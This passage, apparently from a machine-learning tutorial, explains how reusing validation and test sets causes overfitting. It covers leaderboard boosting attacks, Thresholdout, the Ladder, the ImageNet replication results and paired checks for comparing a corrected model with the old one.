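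Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme case in *The Ladder*, called a boosting attack. A competitor submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 100 test images in two classes and 100 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 62% and the majority vote about 71%, but the vote's accuracy on new images would still be 50%. With k submissions and n test images, the false gain from the vote grows with √(k/n), much faster than the √((log k)/n) gain from keeping the best submission.

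An analyst can overfit to the validation set without cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in each. The final classifier combined the 500 of these with the largest training correlations.

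The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both the training and held-out sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The held-out score didn't reveal the overfitting because the held-out set had helped to choose the variables. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validating the correlations would not have solved the problem either, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the variables and to judge the result.

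### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the analyst learns from each use of the held-out set. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst has full access to the training data but can query the held-out data only through these steps:

1. Compute the new model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, report the training score.
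3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Thresholdout compares a model's scores on the training and held-out data. If the scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst sees the held-out score with noise added, which hides the influence of any single example. This approach comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing individuals' data. If the output hardly depends on any one held-out example, later models can't adapt much to those examples. In an experiment where no variable carried information about the label, Thresholdout prevented overfitting. When 20 variables did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

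The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the theorem's constants are so large that keeping the answers for eight models within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence requires nearly a million held-out examples, even with the smallest possible budget. About 290 would be enough if the eight models were fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings and still had 10,000 held-out examples.

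Thresholdout is also poorly suited to fine-tuning on a small set. A model that has memorised the examples it was fitted on scores 100% on them, so almost every query would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget.

SparseValidate, a second algorithm in the same paper, is easier to adapt. It answers yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of yeses. Suppose an engineer asks of each new model, "Does it beat the default by at least six points?" and stops at the first yes. If each question would have had a 0.5% chance of a false yes had it been fixed in advance, the eighth question has at most nine times that chance, or 4.5%, however the engineer chose it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts answers to yes or no, and aims to work with a wider class of hypotheses than the reusable holdout.

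### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organisers need to know only the best model so far. A new submission gets a score only if it beats the previous best error rate by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best score, and the competitor learns nothing from small fluctuations.

One version needs no preset margin. It compares the two models example by example and requires the improvement to exceed

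s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between their losses. In the previous section's comparison of two settings on 200 birds, the margin is about 2.2 points, so a two-point lead gets no new score and a six-point lead does.

This test is lenient. Blum and Hardt compare it to a significance level of 0.15 and call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated tests or adaptive choices.

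In a simulated boosting attack on 4,000 labels, the usual leaderboard, which reports every score to five decimal places, became badly biased. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the same number of random guesses. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 examples behind the public leaderboard. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

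The theory is too weak to help with small validation sets. With 200 examples and eight models, the bound in the paper allows errors of almost 50 points, whatever the margin. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows with the cube of the desired precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses randomness to reduce the error with n examples from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

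The practical idea applies at any size, though. *Climbing a shaky ladder* treats hyperparameter tuning, and even adaptive early stopping, as cases of the same problem. An engineer who ignores every improvement smaller than the noise is using a version of the Ladder.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested how much this had distorted the results by repeating the original collection procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and running existing models on them.

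Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

- **The adaptivity gap** comes from tuning on the old test images.
- **The distribution gap** comes from systematic differences between the old and new images.
- **The generalisation gap** comes from chance in drawing the new images.

Chance cannot explain the drops, because a 95% confidence interval with 10,000 images extends at most one percentage point either side. Recent models lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if tuning on the old images were the main cause, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

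The distribution gap looks like the main cause of the accuracy drop. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels, that differed in how often human annotators had agreed that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images for the version with the most similar annotator agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most agreement.

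The slopes don't rule out a small adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have reduced accuracy on new data by about the same amount for all models. A gap that grows with model accuracy could also be hard to see, because harder images alone can produce a steep slope. In the simple model of image difficulty they use to explain the straight lines, a shift that lowers one classifier from 95% to 85% would lower another from 98% to only 93%. A three-point lead would become a lead of more than seven points, so the better classifier could overfit somewhat and still widen its lead.

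One likely reason for the small effect is that the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, which allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it. Shared errors had the same effect in the earlier calculation. Benchmark size also matters. With 10,000 images instead of 100, the measured accuracy of the best of eight settings, all with a true accuracy of 92%, would be only 0.4 points too high.

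### Measuring the gain from tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly. Their study, from October 2026, covers two image or signal datasets and three language tasks, with eight models for each. For every model, they ran this procedure 30 times:

1. Draw a training set from the pool of examples with replacement, and divide the examples left over equally into a validation set and a test set.
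2. Train the model with 30 random combinations of settings, including the random seed.
3. Find the combination with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy.
4. Subtract the first one's test accuracy from the second one's.

This required 36,000 trained models. The language models started from pretrained weights and updated every layer, so that part of the study is close to ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, each average gap covers all eight models:

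| Dataset | Test examples | Average gap | Range over models | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA, grammatical sentences | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.2–0.9 | 20% |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.0–1.6 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D, simplified digits | 736 | 1.1 points | 0.7–1.6 | 41% |
| RTE, entailment | 509 | 1.8 points | 1.3–2.8 | 26% |

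Each gap also estimates how far the best test score overstates the model's true accuracy. The validation and test sets are equally large random samples, so choosing on either one produces equally good models on average, and the difference in test accuracy is all selection bias. A check on CIFAR-10 supports this. On 2,000 separately collected images, the models chosen by validation accuracy averaged 86.16% and those chosen by test accuracy averaged 86.12%.

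Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant gap between the two methods for all 40 combinations of model and dataset. The test-tuned model has the highest test score by definition, so the gap can't be negative, and its significance mainly confirms that the two methods sometimes choose different settings. The gap sizes in the table are more useful than the significance results.

In 35 of the 40 combinations, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Both methods produced the same ranking of the eight models on three datasets, and on each of the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm when every model in a comparison is tuned that way, and they encourage researchers to report it openly.

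Models trained directly on the test labels reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy. Choosing among 30 settings with the same labels produced less than a tenth of that false gain, so it overfits much less than training the weights on them.

The result is less reassuring with only a few hundred held-out examples. If the bias grows with 1/√n, the 1.8 points on RTE become 2.9 points with 200 examples and 4.1 with 100. The bias would grow faster as the sample shrinks if some settings are truly better than others, because a worse setting is more likely to be selected on a smaller sample. For worst-group accuracy, the relevant sample size is that of the smallest group, which may be 20.

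The search was also less likely to overfit the validation set than ordinary tuning, because it drew all its settings at random, whereas an engineer usually adjusts each choice after seeing the last score. The rankings came from averages over 30 runs, while someone adapting a real model usually has one split and makes one decision. The experiments did not include a shift between validation and test data.

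Noise is as likely to favour the old model as the new one, but the bias from tuning on the test set favours only the new one. The argument that all models benefit equally therefore does not apply when an engineer compares a tuned model with the untuned original.

### Checks before the corrected model replaces the old one

The engineer should finalize the new model and the criterion for accepting it before scoring anything on the test set. If the model fails and the engineer adjusts it in response, the test set has become selection data, and the next version needs a newly labeled test set.

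Both models should classify the same test images. What matters is how many of the old model's mistakes the new one fixes and how many correct answers it breaks. Suppose a test set has 300 birds and the new model raises the number of correct answers from 255 to 270:

| Group | Birds | Old model correct | Fixed | Broken | New model correct | 95% interval for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
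| Landbird on land | 120 | 117 | 0 | 5 | 112 | 87–97% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 8 | 1 | 35 | 73–96% |
| Waterbird on water | 100 | 95 | 0 | 3 | 92 | 85–96% |
| Waterbird on land | 40 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 62–89% |
| All | 300 | 255 | 24 | 9 | 270 | |

The new model correctly classifies 24 birds that the old model got wrong and misclassifies nine that the old model got right. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.4% of the time. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from 1.3 to 8.7. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of birds would give an interval from −0.3 to 10.3, which includes zero. Blum and Hardt also use paired tests, because competing classifiers often fail on the same examples.

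The intervals for each group are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Recht and colleagues also use. They are based on the binomial distribution and remain valid for small groups. Accuracy on waterbirds on land has clearly improved, from 37.5% to 77.5%, but its true value could be between 62% and 89%. Confirming that it is at least 75% would require more test images from that group.

The overall gain also depends on the test set's mixture of groups. If the groups were weighted by their shares of the Waterbirds training images, the same changes would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points, because the new model misclassifies some common cases that the old one got right. A separate test on source data would measure that loss more accurately, and the engineer has to decide whether it is acceptable.

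A good result on one split may be luck. Repeating the whole procedure with different fitting and selection parts and different random seeds, without using the final test set, shows how much the result varies. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the last layer on FMoW raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, but the standard deviation over three runs was 5.5 points, so another run could easily show a loss. Repeated splits of one small set share most of their examples, so the variation between them understates how much a new set of labeled examples could change the result.

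If the application uses the model's probabilities, the engineer should check their calibration as well as the accuracy. Suppose the model assigns probabilities above 90% to its predictions on 60 test images, with an average of 96%. About 58 of those predictions should be correct. If only 51 are, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, and the model is overconfident. Fine-tuning on balanced groups can also make the probabilities less accurate, because rare classes are overrepresented in those groups. Adjusting the probabilities to the true class shares may fix this, but the engineer should fit the adjustment on the selection part and use the test set only to check it.

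A random test split comes from the same place and period as the fitting data, and adding more images doesn't change that. Classifiers lost over ten points on the ImageNet replication, even though it closely followed the original procedure. A sample from a later month, another camera or another hospital is a better guide to performance after deployment. With 200 ordinary test images and 100 from a new hospital, a fall from 90% to 80% would be a little over two standard errors, enough to justify collecting more. Both the old and corrected models should classify the new sample, because the old one may lose just as much accuracy there. If the corrected model no longer fixes more errors than it introduces, it has probably learned something specific to the first site.
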